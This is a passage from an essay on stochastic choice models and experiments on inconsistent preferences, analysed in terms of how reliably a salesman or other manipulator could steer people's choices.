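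Susceptibility to anchoring or framing is also a difference, between the answers someone would give with and without the influence. The tests used by Hedge and colleagues involved neither anchoring nor framing, so their figures don't apply here, but the same statistical problem arises. It is probably worse for a manipulator, because few people will answer the same question hundreds of times. A homeowner who falls for an anchor today and resists one next month may be no less susceptible than before.

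*Reliability and statistical power* (2026) describes the same paradox in many other well-known psychological effects. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025), the problem also weakens comparisons between groups, so an insurer who compared older and younger customers might underestimate a real difference in how easily they could be swayed.

Better measurement can reveal stable differences that ordinary tests miss. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes versions of these tasks that made people pay more attention to the conflicting information. Some gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) tested more than 250 participants and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, although stable scores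 may require more than one session. A company that records someone's responses for months might learn much more about how susceptible that person is than a salesman can in one visit.

### How noise can create a bias

A manipulator's methods may also make his targets less consistent. Pressure and flattery often aim at quick, intuitive reactions. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites a commentary by Gilhooly and Sleeman, who argue that intuitive thinking is more prone to occasion noise than deliberate thinking because mood and recent experiences affect it more. If so, hurrying a customer could make her easier to sway on average but less predictable. This is a theoretical point, though, and the size of any trade-off is unclear.

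Noise can also favour the manipulator by pushing judgments in a predictable direction. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason about probability according to the correct rules, but with random errors, and that these errors explain several well-known biases. Suppose the homeowner estimates the chance of a flood by counting the past years she remembers as having floods. Floods occurred in 10% of the years, but she has a 10% chance of misremembering each year, turning a flood year into a dry one or the reverse. On average she will count floods in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the years. Most years were dry, so most of her errors add floods, and in this way random errors make a rare event seem more common.

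Costello and Watts tested their theory on combinations of probabilities in which such errors should cancel out. One combination adds the chance of rain to the chance of wind, then subtracts the chance of both and the chance of at least one. The correct result is zero, and under their theory the result from people's estimates also averages zero, however noisy those estimates are. In data from two experiments, people's judgments came very close to the correct values for these combinations, even though their individual estimates showed the usual biases. If the theory holds for floods, the homeowner's estimate will change from day to day but will usually be too high. An insurance salesman could profit from that bias without knowing her estimate on any particular day.

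## What limit does each model of random choice imply?

How high a salesman could raise his steering rate with a customer depends on where the randomness enters her choice. Models of choice differ on this, so two models can imply the same consistency rate but very different limits on what he can do. Kovalenko and colleagues sort the models into families. In some, the values she puts on the options fluctuate, and she always takes whichever option she values more at the time. In others, the values are fixed but the rule for choosing between the options is random. In still others, she has several sets of preferences and acts on different ones on different occasions.

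### A value gap and some noise

The idea of fluctuating values goes back to Thurstone's 1927 paper. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* describes how people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. An observer who judges the same pair repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each item makes on her must fluctuate. A sample of handwriting looks a little better than usual at one moment and a little worse at another, and she picks whichever of the two samples looks better at the time. Thurstone modelled these fluctuations with a normal distribution, or bell curve.

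Economists call this a random utility model. Each option has a value, a random term raises or lowers it, and the person picks the option that comes out highest. With two options, only the difference between them matters. Write g for the initial value gap in favour of the option the manipulator wants, which is negative if the person leans the other way, and d for his push. Then

steering rate = F(g + d)

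where the curve F turns a value gap into a choice probability. It gives 50% at a gap of zero and rises as the gap grows. If the noise is normal, F is the cumulative normal curve and the model is known as probit. The logit model uses the logistic curve, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which has nearly the same shape and is easier to calculate.

Logit can also come from a random rule. In Luce's 1959 model, choice probabilities are proportional to the options' values, so a person chooses an option three times as often as its rival if it is worth three times as much. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is equivalent to logit. If the options are worth a and b, then a / (a + b) equals F(ln a − ln b), where F is the logistic function, so Luce's rule limits the salesman just as fluctuating values would.

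The economist Daniel McFadden, who published his logit analysis in 1974, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. He had in mind a population with varied tastes, like Barton's, but here the noise is inconsistency in one person's choices.

Suppose the salesman wants to sell the expensive kettle to a shopper who leans towards the cheaper one. The noise is logistic with a scale of one unit, and g is −1. With no push, she buys the expensive kettle 27% of the time. A push of 2 raises this to 73%, a push of 4 to 95%, and a push of 10 to 99.99%. A large enough push can reach any rate short of 100%, so this kind of noise sets no absolute limit.

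Capping how hard the salesman can push does limit his chance of success. If he can't push harder than D, that chance is at most F(g + D), which is 73% for this shopper if D is 2. Randomised smoothing, a defence for classifiers, relies on similar reasoning. Engineers add random noise to a classifier's input to limit how much a small alteration can change the result.

We can also work backwards from a rate p to the push it requires:

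d = ln[p / (1 − p)] − g

For this shopper, a push of 5.6 succeeds 99% of the time, and a push of 7.9 succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires increasing the push by about 2.3.

The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so a small push moves people most when they are close to indifferent. At a choice probability of 50%, a push of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. At 95% it adds about half a point, and at 99% about a tenth. The effect is just as small for people who prefer the other option equally strongly. A push of 2 raises the shopper's probability by 46 points, the most it can raise anyone's, but it raises a probability of 1% only to 7%.

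More noise helps the salesman while his push is too weak to make the shopper prefer the expensive kettle, and hurts him once she prefers it. If we double the noise and keep the value gap at −1, she buys the expensive kettle 38% of the time with no push, 62% with a push of 2 and 82% with a push of 4.

A customer's mood swings add noise of this kind only to the extent that they affect the two options differently. Thurstone pointed out that someone in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both samples of handwriting, in which case most of the effect cancels out. If each option's value fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). Suppose σ is 1 and the target option is ahead by 1 after the push. With normal noise, the steering rate is 76% if the fluctuations are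 independent and 99% if their correlation is 0.9.

### The price of the last few per cent

How fast the steering rate approaches 100% depends on how often extreme noise occurs. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) points out that F can be any cumulative distribution and gives examples besides the normal and the logistic. Uniform noise never exceeds a fixed amount, so its F is a straight line that reaches exactly 0 and 1. Cauchy noise is usually modest but produces extreme values far more often than normal noise.

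The table gives the push the salesman would need under each kind of noise. To make the rows comparable, I stretched each curve so that the shopper still buys the expensive kettle 27% of the time with no push and 73% of the time with a push of 2.

| Type of noise | Push for 95% | Push for 99% | Push for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Logistic | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
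| Cauchy | 8.1 | 37 | 360 |

When the probability of a sale is between 27% and 73%, the four curves differ by less than two percentage points, so an experimenter who had seen only fairly close choices would struggle to tell them apart. But with uniform noise, a push of 3.2 makes the sale certain, while with Cauchy noise the salesman would need a push more than a hundred times as large to fail only once in a thousand attempts. The experimenter therefore can't infer from data on people who are close to indifferent how reliably a strong influence would work.

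A push of 6 is also hard to interpret. Thurstone called his scale of values an artificial construct, and he defined its units so that the fluctuations would be normal. Nobody can look up how many of these units a compliment or £10,000 is worth. The model implies that the steering rate approaches 100% as the push grows without limit, but it doesn't imply that real pushes can grow that way.

In one version of the model they can't. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, describe the contextual utility model of the economist Nathaniel Wilcox, which judges a value gap against the range of outcomes on offer:

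choice probability = F(λ × value gap / value range)

Here λ measures the person's precision, and the value range is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. Whether someone chooses between £2 and £1 or between £10,000 and £1, the gap is the whole range, so the fraction is 1. It can never be higher, so no bribe can raise the steering rate above F(λ).

This limit is absolute but may be very high. Butler and colleagues use a λ of 5 with normal noise for illustration, which would put the limit at about one failure in 3.5 million. With a λ of 2, the limit would be a 97.7% success rate.

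### Lapses of attention

A distracted shopper may pick a kettle without comparing the options. Perception researchers have long allowed for this. Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, give the response curve a separate parameter for errors unrelated to the stimulus, and this parameter sets the curve's upper bound. *Fitting the psychometric function* attributes such errors to lapses of attention or faulty equipment.

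Suppose a person lapses on a share ε of occasions and then picks either of two options with equal probability. The steering rate becomes

(1 − ε) × F(g + d) + ε / 2

With a lapse rate of 4%, she responds without regard to the options on 4 occasions in 100, and on 2 of those she picks the wrong one from the manipulator's point of view. His limit is now 98%, however strong his push. (Wichmann and Hill use "lapse rate" for the part missing at the top of the curve, so they would put it at 2%.)

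| Push | Unit noise | Double noise | Unit noise and 4% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 93% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 98% |

When a manipulator's push is weak or moderate, lapses make much less difference than doubling the noise does. Lapses matter most when he can push very hard, because they are then the only thing that makes the outcome uncertain.

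The 98% limit depends on lapses splitting evenly between the two options. With ten options, a lapsing shopper would pick the target only one time in ten, and the limit would be 96.4%. But people who aren't paying attention probably don't choose at random. They may click the largest button or leave a checkbox unchanged, and a manipulator who designs the page can make those actions select his target. The limit is 100% if every lapse favors him and 96% if none does.

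Lapses could in principle explain all the inconsistency in the experiments with gambles. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people gave the same answer 80.7% of the time. If everyone had clear preferences and lapsed equally often, a lapse rate of about 22% would produce this figure, and nobody could steer these people more than 89.2% of the time. If evenly spread logistic noise produced the same figure instead, there would be no absolute limit. Each person would have a value gap of about 2.1 in favour of their usual choice, and a push of 6.7 would get them to make the other choice 99% of the time.

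Lapses alone are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. Someone who lapsed on 22% of occasions would choose even a dominated option, one that is worse in some respect and better in none, about 11% of the time. Butler and colleagues report that people very rarely choose dominated lotteries when the dominance is easy to see. They also cite earlier work which found that an error rate that stays the same whatever the options is an inadequate model of most choices. Lapses are better seen as a small addition to the other sources of noise, and their frequency determines whether the absolute limit matters in practice.

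### Preferences that differ from day to day

In a random-preference model, a person makes no errors. She has several preference states, which Butler and colleagues compare to moods or states of mind, and on each occasion she acts fully in line with one of them. The probability that she chooses an option is the share of states in which she ranks it first.

Butler and colleagues illustrate the model with a person who has twenty equally likely states. In each state, she values a sum of money x at xʳ. Across the states, r rises in equal steps from 0.1, which makes her extremely cautious, to 1.5, which makes her fond of risk. Suppose someone wants her to take a 25% chance of £40 instead of £10 for certain. She takes the gamble in the 7 states where r is above 1, so his steering rate with no push is 35%.

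He could improve the gamble by raising the prize. She chooses the gamble in 12 of the 20 states if the prize is £80, in 16 if it is £400, and in 18 if it is £4,000. He would have to offer more than £10 million for her to choose it in her most cautious state, because in that state she cares a lot about whether she gets a prize but barely cares how large it is. He could also keep the prize at £40 and raise the chance of winning it. She then chooses the gamble in 14 states if the chance is 50%, in 18 if it is 75%, and in all 20 if it is 88%.

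In the random-preference model, the limit on steering is the share of a person's preference states in which the manipulator can make the target the best option. If a shopper is determined to buy nothing on one morning in ten, and no pitch can change her mind on those mornings, the limit is 90%. If the manipulator can make the target the best option in every state, as with the 88% chance, the limit is 100%. With random preferences, unlike with logistic noise, a push of ordinary size can therefore make the choice certain.

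A manipulator may need different pushes for different states. A shopper might want a bargain on 60% of days and the finest kettle on the other 40%. Calling a kettle a bargain persuades her on bargain days and puts her off on the others, and praising its quality does the reverse. A salesman who can't tell which kind of day it is should always talk about price, and he will succeed 60% of the time. One who can tell will succeed every time. This model therefore has two limits, one for a manipulator who must use the same push every time and another for one who can fit it to the person's state.

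An experiment by Butler and colleagues with 138 people at the University of East Anglia gives some support to random preferences. It compared a risky bet, a 25% chance of £40, with a safer one, a 90% or 65% chance of £10. Each person chose between each bet and a series of steadily better alternatives, facing every choice at least three times. When the alternatives were certain sums of money, people abandoned the safer bet abruptly as the sums rose, and the risky bet more gradually. The usual interpretation is that they valued the risky bet less consistently. But when the alternatives were chances of winning £60, they abandoned the safer bet more gradually than the risky one. Just under three-quarters of the participants individually showed this reversal, and about one in seven showed the opposite.

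If each bet had its own fixed amount of noise, the same bet would be noisier in both series. Contextual utility could reproduce the first pattern but not the second. The twenty preference states reproduced both, as did a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy that compares the two options with the best lottery that is clearly worse than both. Butler and colleagues don't claim that this settles which model is right, and three answers per question are too few to draw a detailed curve for each person. The result means that a manipulator can't measure how noisy someone's choices about a product are against one rival offer and assume they will be equally noisy against another. The same improvement in a deal may sharply raise the chance that she chooses it over one competitor but raise it only gradually against another.

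### Choosing by gathering evidence

None of these models describes what happens while a person is making up her mind. The drift-diffusion model, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace to work by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978, treats a decision as a process that takes time:

1. The person starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for each option.
2. Moment by moment, she takes in evidence that moves her towards one threshold or the other. The average movement is the drift, which depends on how much better one option is. The rest is noise.
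3. When she reaches a threshold, she chooses that option.

In a simplified version, each piece of evidence moves the shopper one step, towards the target with probability q or away from it with probability 1 − q, and she decides once either option leads by B steps. Reversing every step in a sequence that ends at the target gives a mirror image that ends at the other option. The original sequence has B more steps towards the target than away from it, so it is [q / (1 − q)]ᴮ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the odds that she chooses the target are also [q / (1 − q)]ᴮ.

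If each piece of evidence favours the target with a probability of only 55%, a shopper who waits for a lead of 5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one who waits for a lead of 15 chooses it 95% of the time. When the steps become very small and frequent, the formula becomes

probability of choosing the target = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/s²))

where v is the drift, s is the size of the noise, B is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and the person starts halfway between them. This is the logistic curve again, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that models of this type can be recast as random utility models. If a manipulator can increase the drift without end, his steering rate approaches 100%. If he can't, the largest drift he can produce sets his limit.

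He can also change the other parts of the process. Suppose the evidence leans against the target (q is 45%) and the shopper waits for a lead of 5. She chooses the target 27% of the time. If the salesman hurries her into deciding at a lead of 2, the rate rises to 40%, because she has less time to find out that she prefers the other kettle. Hurrying her further can't raise the rate above 50%, because it only makes her choice more like a coin toss.

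If he also gives the target a head start of one step, perhaps by describing it as the one most people buy, his success rate rises from 27% to 36% with an unhurried shopper and from 40% to 67% with a hurried one. He therefore gains most by both hurrying the shopper and giving the target a head start.

A person who thinks for longer becomes more consistent in this model, but some versions limit how consistent she can become. In versions where the drift varies between occasions, the evidence may favour the target on some occasions and its rival on others. If she deliberates for a very long time, she will almost always choose whichever option the evidence favours on that occasion. The steering rate then approaches the share of occasions on which the manipulator can make the evidence favour the target, as in a random-preference model.

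### When the noise is partly the model's own error

To apply any of these limits to a real customer, someone has to estimate how noisy her choices are. The usual method is to fit a model to her past ones and count whatever it can't explain as noise. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, examines what such estimates contain.

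The researchers combined four studies with 1,650 participants, including students, kidney donors in Iran and a representative panel of Dutch adults. In each of 22 to 50 rounds, participants divided a budget between two assets whose prices changed from round to round. Only one asset would pay out, and each had a 50% chance of being the one. The researchers then fitted a random utility model to each person's choices, with one parameter for risk aversion, one for disappointment aversion (the extra weight the person gave to the lower of the two payoffs) and one for noise.

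A separate calculation split people's departures from the model into inconsistency, meaning choices that no stable ranking of the options could explain, and misfit, meaning choices that a stable ranking could explain but this model couldn't. Both predicted the fitted noise. Among the 208 people who showed no inconsistency, those whom the model described badly still had higher noise estimates.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi also worked out the relationship from three of the studies and used it to predict the noise estimates in the fourth, the Dutch panel. Inconsistency and misfit together accounted for about 82% of the variation in those estimates between people, compared with 33% for inconsistency alone.

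Their simulation shows how large the effect can be. Some simulated investors followed the fitted model. Others first secured up to ten tokens whichever asset paid out, then put everything else into the cheaper asset. The researchers gave both groups the same consistency score, 0.97, where 1 is perfectly consistent. The average noise estimate was 0.034 for investors who followed the model and 0.217 for those who followed the other rule. A third group followed the model less consistently, with a score of 0.88, and its average noise estimate was 0.121. The estimate was therefore higher for consistent investors whose rule the model didn't fit than for less consistent investors who followed the model.

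The main results cover only 906 of the 1,650 people, because for the rest the fitting procedure failed or gave a value for disappointment aversion that the researchers considered unreliable. The studies also measured whether a person's choices at different prices were consistent with each other, not whether the person would give the same answer to the same question twice. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi don't claim to know how much of fitted noise is misfit in general, and all four studies used the same kind of task. But the problem arises for any model whose random term includes everything the model doesn't otherwise explain.

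A logit model can give the wrong limit if the person is actually following a rule, and this applies to the worked example with the kettles too. Suppose a bank fits a logit model to an investor's past decisions and concludes that using flattery and urgency, with a push of 2, would raise her chance of buying a risky product from 27% to 73%. In fact, she turns down anything that could leave her with less than £1,000. If the product breaks that rule, flattery and urgency will fail every time. A rival bank that had noticed the rule could guarantee that she would be left with at least £1,000, and might then sell to her every time.

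## Does inconsistency disappear when one option is clearly better?

How reliably a strong push can steer people depends on how often they still reverse their choices when one option is much better than the other. If a shopper stops changing her mind once the expensive kettle is plainly the better buy, a salesman can reliably sell it to her by making it look that way. If she still takes the other kettle on one visit in ten, whatever the offer, he can't get her to choose the expensive one more than 90% of the time. Models of random choice allow for both possibilities, so we need experiments to find out which is right.

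When a judgment has a right answer, such as which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter, people have long been known to make more mistakes the smaller the difference is. Experimenters can measure that difference directly, but they can't directly measure how much someone prefers one gamble to another. They have to infer her strength of preference, meaning how far apart the two options are in value for her, from her choices, and the reasoning can easily become circular. If she keeps changing her answer, we conclude that the options must be close in value, and then we use their closeness to explain the changes.

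### The case for deliberate randomisation

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) argued in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that how close two gambles are in value explains little of the inconsistency in people's choices between them. In their view, many people vary their answers on purpose because they prefer a mixture of the two options to either one alone.

Expected utility theory rules out preferring a random mixture of two gambles to the better one, because the mixture's value lies between theirs. But suppose a woman can't decide how cautious to be. Gamble A is worth £10 to her when she feels bold and £6 when she feels cautious, while gamble B is worth £6 when she feels bold and £10 when she feels cautious. If she judges each option by its lower valuation, both gambles are worth £6. Tossing a coin between them is worth nearly £8 in either frame of mind, so she would rather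 toss the coin.

To test the idea, Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes, in tokens worth five cents each. The students saw every pair three times, with other questions in between. Later they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, and the experimenters told them in advance about the repeats. A passing mood is a poor explanation for answers that change within seconds, though it might explain a change half an hour later. A computer picked one round to pay out, so a student who varied her answers was in effect choosing a mixture of the two lotteries.

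The experimenters sorted the pairs of lotteries into three types. In dominated pairs, one lottery was worse in some respect and better in none. In easy pairs, one lottery was clearly more attractive, and in hard pairs, neither was.

| Pair | Gap between average prizes (tokens) | Changed answer, spaced repeats | Changed answer, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated 1 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Dominated 2 | 0.5 | 6% | not asked |
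| Dominated 3 | 97.5 | 1% | not asked |
| Easy 1 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| Easy 2 | 50.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Easy 3 | 59.75 | 0% | not asked |
| Hard 1 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| Hard 2 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| Hard 3 | 7.25 | 48% | 33% |
| Hard 4 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

When the repeats were spaced out, 90% of the students changed at least one answer, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Two assistants classified the explanations that students in the second group wrote afterwards. Of the 52 students whose explanations they classified the same way, 41 had varied their answers on purpose, usually to spread their risk. Six had changed their minds, and none reported a mistake. With repeats in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over a hard pair the first time and two seconds each time after that, about as long as it takes to move a mouse and click. They therefore seem to have made a plan the first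 time and then carried it out.

The experimenters also offered each pair once with a third option, a computerised coin toss that would choose for the students and cost one token, and 29% of them paid for it at least once.

### The reply from strength of preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed these data and found the old pattern in them. The gap between average prizes is at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and at least 15 in the easy pairs, because of how Agranov and Ortoleva chose the pairs. In a pilot, they labelled a pair easy if people answered quickly and mostly agreed, and hard if people answered slowly and split about evenly. People are slow and divided when two options are close in value, so the label "hard" already contained most of the information about the gap. Agranov and Ortoleva put both the label and the gap into one statistical analysis, found that the label had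 most of the explanatory power, and concluded that the gap mattered little. With no pairs whose gap fell between 7.25 and 15 tokens, the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the gap from that of the label.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then gave 103 students in Zurich the seven pairs from the second half of the Los Angeles experiment and 30 new ones, most of which were between the easy and hard pairs in difficulty. They repeated each pair four times in random order. To avoid the circular argument, they estimated each student's taste for risk from 20 other pairs that appeared only once, and used it to calculate the value gaps in the repeated pairs. Students answered more consistently when the value gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs.

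In the second part of the experiment, the students could deliberately randomize between the two lotteries in each pair. They chose one of five urns, each holding four balls marked A or B, and a random draw from the urn decided which lottery they got. This let them set the probability of getting A at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, the same proportions that four repeated choices can produce.

| Type of pair | Varied over four repeats | Asked for a mixed urn |
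|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50.5% | 49.3% |
| New | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Easy | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Dominated | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The two columns are similar, as we'd expect if people reversed their choices to get the mixtures they wanted. But they could also be similar because close options lead to both reversals and mixing. To test between these explanations, the researchers compared each student's urn for a pair with that student's four earlier answers. The earlier answers matched the urn's proportions in only 15% of the 945 cases where students asked for a mixture.

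Someone who wants A 75% of the time, and decides independently on each occasion, will choose it exactly three times out of four only 42% of the time, so even people who randomise will often fail to match their preferred proportions exactly. If people had been randomising in the proportions they later asked for, about 41% of the 945 cases should have matched, and about 25% should have had four identical answers. In the published counts, 61% had four identical answers, so most people who asked for a mixture hadn't been mixing. In about half of the 716 cases in which people did vary, they later asked for an urn with only one kind of ball. The urns always came second, so some students may have changed their minds in between, but it would take a great many changes of mind to produce such a poor match.

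In another experiment, the same team offered 221 people online a coin toss that was sometimes free and sometimes cost 10p, 30p or 50p. They took it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it wasn't, and 165 of them never paid for it. When no coin was on offer, the same people varied their answers in 32% of cases, far more often than they paid to randomise.

People rarely paid for a coin toss, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out, about an earlier experiment of this kind, that people who want to randomise can do so in their heads for free. A coin also offers only a 50–50 mixture, and in Zurich only 337 of the 945 mixtures were 50–50. Shi and colleagues instead charged people 0.10 yuan to choose for themselves and let a computer choose at random for free. About 78% let the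 computer choose at least once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that this experiment kept adjusting one option to the person's previous answers, which pushed the two options towards equal value, where people have least reason to pay to choose.

Changes in answers between back-to-back repeats are harder to dismiss as noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept them as convincing evidence that people like to randomise when someone makes the possibility obvious, although they add that announcing three identical questions may suggest to people that they ought to vary their answers. They also note that fresh noise on each repeat could change answers even within seconds. But two-second answers leave little time to reconsider, so the students' own explanation, that they were spreading their bets, seems better here.

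The two teams' main findings are compatible. People do hedge when they know they will be asked the same question three times and only one answer will count. When they don't expect to see a question again, their reversals mostly have another cause. The salesman's customers are in the second situation, since a shopper rarely knows that she will choose between the same two kettles on three visits and pay for only one of her choices.

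### Do people want the mixtures they make?

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people who mix two options prefer the mixture to either option alone. Participants used a slider to combine two lotteries in whatever proportions they liked. Later they used a slider again to choose between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries. If a participant had made the mixture because she liked it best, she should move the slider all the way to it. But if she had put 70% on lottery A only because she leaned towards A, she should favour A over the mixture, which includes some of the lottery she likes less.

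Only 14.8% of the mixtures passed the test for a real taste for mixing, fewer than the 18.2% that would have passed if people had moved the sliders at random. A noisy preference for one of the lotteries fitted 75.7%, but random sliders would have fitted 60% to 69%. Adeney's results are therefore strong evidence against a taste for mixing but only moderate evidence for noise. The noisy account did about as well in another version of the experiment, in which people made ten repeated choices instead of using a slider.

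Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) argue in *Beyond Noise* that inconsistency persists even when one option is clearly better. They repeated the Los Angeles design in Rome with 109 students and new lotteries. When the repeats were spaced out, students varied their answers in 34% of cases on easy pairs and 38% on hard ones. When the repeats came in a row, the rates were 20% and 27%. If easy pairs produce almost as many reversals as hard ones, the closeness of the options looks like a poor explanation for inconsistency.

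However, the easy pairs were not very easy. One was a choice between a 37.5% chance of winning 10 and a 12.5% chance of winning 30, which are worth the same on average. In the pilot, 71% of people preferred the first, hardly more than the 68% who chose the same option in one of the hard pairs. Manghi and colleagues conclude that reversals don't depend on how close the average prizes are, but their results were mixed. The gap between the average prizes made no difference in one analysis, but in two others that also accounted for whether the attractions of the two lotteries conflicted, people switched less when the gap was larger.

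Students chose least consistently when one lottery had the better chance of the top prize but the other was better on average or less likely to pay nothing. Manghi and colleagues think people facing this conflict mostly take the sensible option but occasionally try for the top prize. Customers would probably waver in the same way over a handsome but overpriced kettle, and lowering the price might steady them more than adding attractive features would.

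A further replication, in Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, also supports deliberate mixing. They tracked the mouse as people moved it to each answer, since a path that bends towards the other option suggests that the person is torn. When the repeats came in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first choice, which they read as a sign of planning. When the repeats were spaced out, the paths bent about as much each time. They argue that noise within each decision would have made the bending fluctuate, and that people were instead balancing their choices over the whole session. But familiarity with the question might also straighten the path, as it shortens response times.

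Whichever side of this dispute is right, a manipulator can overcome the inconsistency by making the target option look sufficiently better than the alternatives. The deliberate mixer Agranov and Ortoleva describe chooses a mixture because each option looks better from one of her points of view. If the manipulator can make the target look better from all of them, any mixture is worse than the target and she has no reason to mix. A person with noisy preferences also becomes more consistent, but gradually, as the target's advantage grows.

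In both easy pairs in Zurich, where reversals had almost vanished, the better lottery paid more than twice as much on average as the other. One pair offered 85 points for certain against a lottery that averaged 34.5. Few salesmen can double the value of what they sell, and most would do well to reach the middle of the range, where people still varied in about 16% of cases. Inconsistency could therefore still limit how reliably influences of ordinary strength work.

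### Options that are worse in every way

Choices where one option dominates the other are the best place to look for errors that no manipulation can remove. People who still choose the dominated option must have misread the question, pressed the wrong key or not cared.

People very rarely change their answer when one option is clearly better, even when little is at stake. In the first dominated pair in Los Angeles, one lottery paid 98 tokens for certain and the other paid 103. Nobody changed their answer in six repeats. In the second hard pair, the average prizes differed by a similar amount, 5.5 tokens, and 45% of the students changed their answer. A model in which noise shifts the value of each option separately can't easily explain this contrast, because similar gaps should produce similar numbers of errors. Models in which a person's taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next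 do better. A change in taste for risk can't reverse the choice between 98 and 103 tokens, because 103 is better however cautious or bold someone feels. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace these models to Loomes and Sugden, who tested several models of random choice in 1998.

A manipulator can therefore get a dependable choice from a small push by making one option clearly better. Suppose the salesman puts two versions of the expensive kettle side by side, identical except that one costs £5 more. Hardly anyone will take the more expensive one. He gains less from this than he might hope, because it only settles which version of that kettle people prefer, and they can still buy the cheap kettle instead.

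People still sometimes choose inconsistently when one option is clearly better. In Zurich, 4 of the 103 students changed their answer at least once over four repeats of the dominated pair, which would mean an error on about 1% of choices if everyone were equally prone to slip. In Los Angeles, students made no errors in 240 choices when the repeats of a dominated pair came in a row, but this doesn't rule out a true error rate of up to about 1.2%. In Adamo and Coricelli's replication, 24% of people changed at least one answer on a dominated pair when the repeats were spaced out, compared with 6% in the original. Assuming three repeats of three dominated pairs, as in Los Angeles, the error rate would be about 3% in the replication and 0.7% in the original.

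Some of these errors may not be lapses of attention, which should be equally common whatever the options are. All the changes in Los Angeles came from the other two dominated pairs, mostly from the one where the better lottery was worth half a token (2.5 cents) more on average. Only a handful of students changed their answers, so this could be chance. Or people may stop checking when little depends on the answer, in which case a larger difference would remove some of the remaining errors too.

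In online experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let people toss a coin instead of choosing between two lotteries when one dominated the other. People took the coin toss 5.2% of the time in the experiment with prices, and about 3% of the time in another where it was always free. A coin picks the worse lottery half the time, so coin tosses alone would make a manipulator fail in between 1% and 3% of the choices he tries to steer.

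Lapse rates in experiments on perception are similar. Researchers usually expect a trained person judging sights or sounds to lapse on no more than a few per cent of trials. In 2021, Pisupati and colleagues challenged the usual explanation, inattention, in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of rats that judged signals they could see, hear or both. The rats lapsed less when they could both see and hear the signal. When the experimenters changed the reward for one of the two responses, only the lapses towards that response changed. Simple inattention should affect both responses equally, so the researchers concluded that the rats were occasionally trying an action to find out whether it was still rewarded.

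If human lapses work the same way, the limit they place on manipulation isn't fixed. A customer who occasionally tries another brand out of curiosity may stop once she is sure she would regret it, and a seller can try to persuade her of that. But exploring could teach the rats something, because they found out after each response whether it had earned a reward. In the lottery experiments, people learned nothing about their winnings until the end, so exploring would have been pointless, which weakens the comparison.

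Taken at face value, error rates of 1% to 3% on dominated choices mean a manipulator would succeed 97% to 99% of the time with people who are paying attention. But many people don't pay attention. Adeney removed 206 of 900 participants for failing at least one of two comprehension questions. As an extreme case, suppose a quarter of an audience responds at random to an obviously good offer, and the rest make an error 1% of the time. About 87% of the audience would accept. This would be a serious obstacle for a manipulator who has to win over everyone, but one who can choose his targets would avoid inattentive people, or use their inattention by making his option the default.

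### Do higher stakes make people consistent?

Small prizes may explain some of the inconsistency, since people have little reason to think hard about a question worth five cents. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by giving 26 students at the California Institute of Technology one of the hard pairs with prizes ten times as large. One lottery paid $5 or $45, and the other paid between $16 and $28. The students answered three times in a row, and 13 of them (50%) did not choose the same lottery every time, compared with 45% for the same pair at the original stakes.

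With 26 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so a considerable drop could have gone unnoticed. The students also knew about the repeats, and larger prizes give a person more reason to hedge. The result shows that people still vary their choices deliberately at higher stakes, but it provides little evidence about careless reversals.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 225 people each pair of lotteries twice, once with the normal prizes and once with a "tax" that halved every prize. Each time, people could let a free coin toss decide for them. They did so in 4.7% of the normal choices and 5.5% of the taxed ones, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. The study measured how often people handed over a choice, not how often they reversed one, but it suggests that people care a little more about choosing when there is more to gain.

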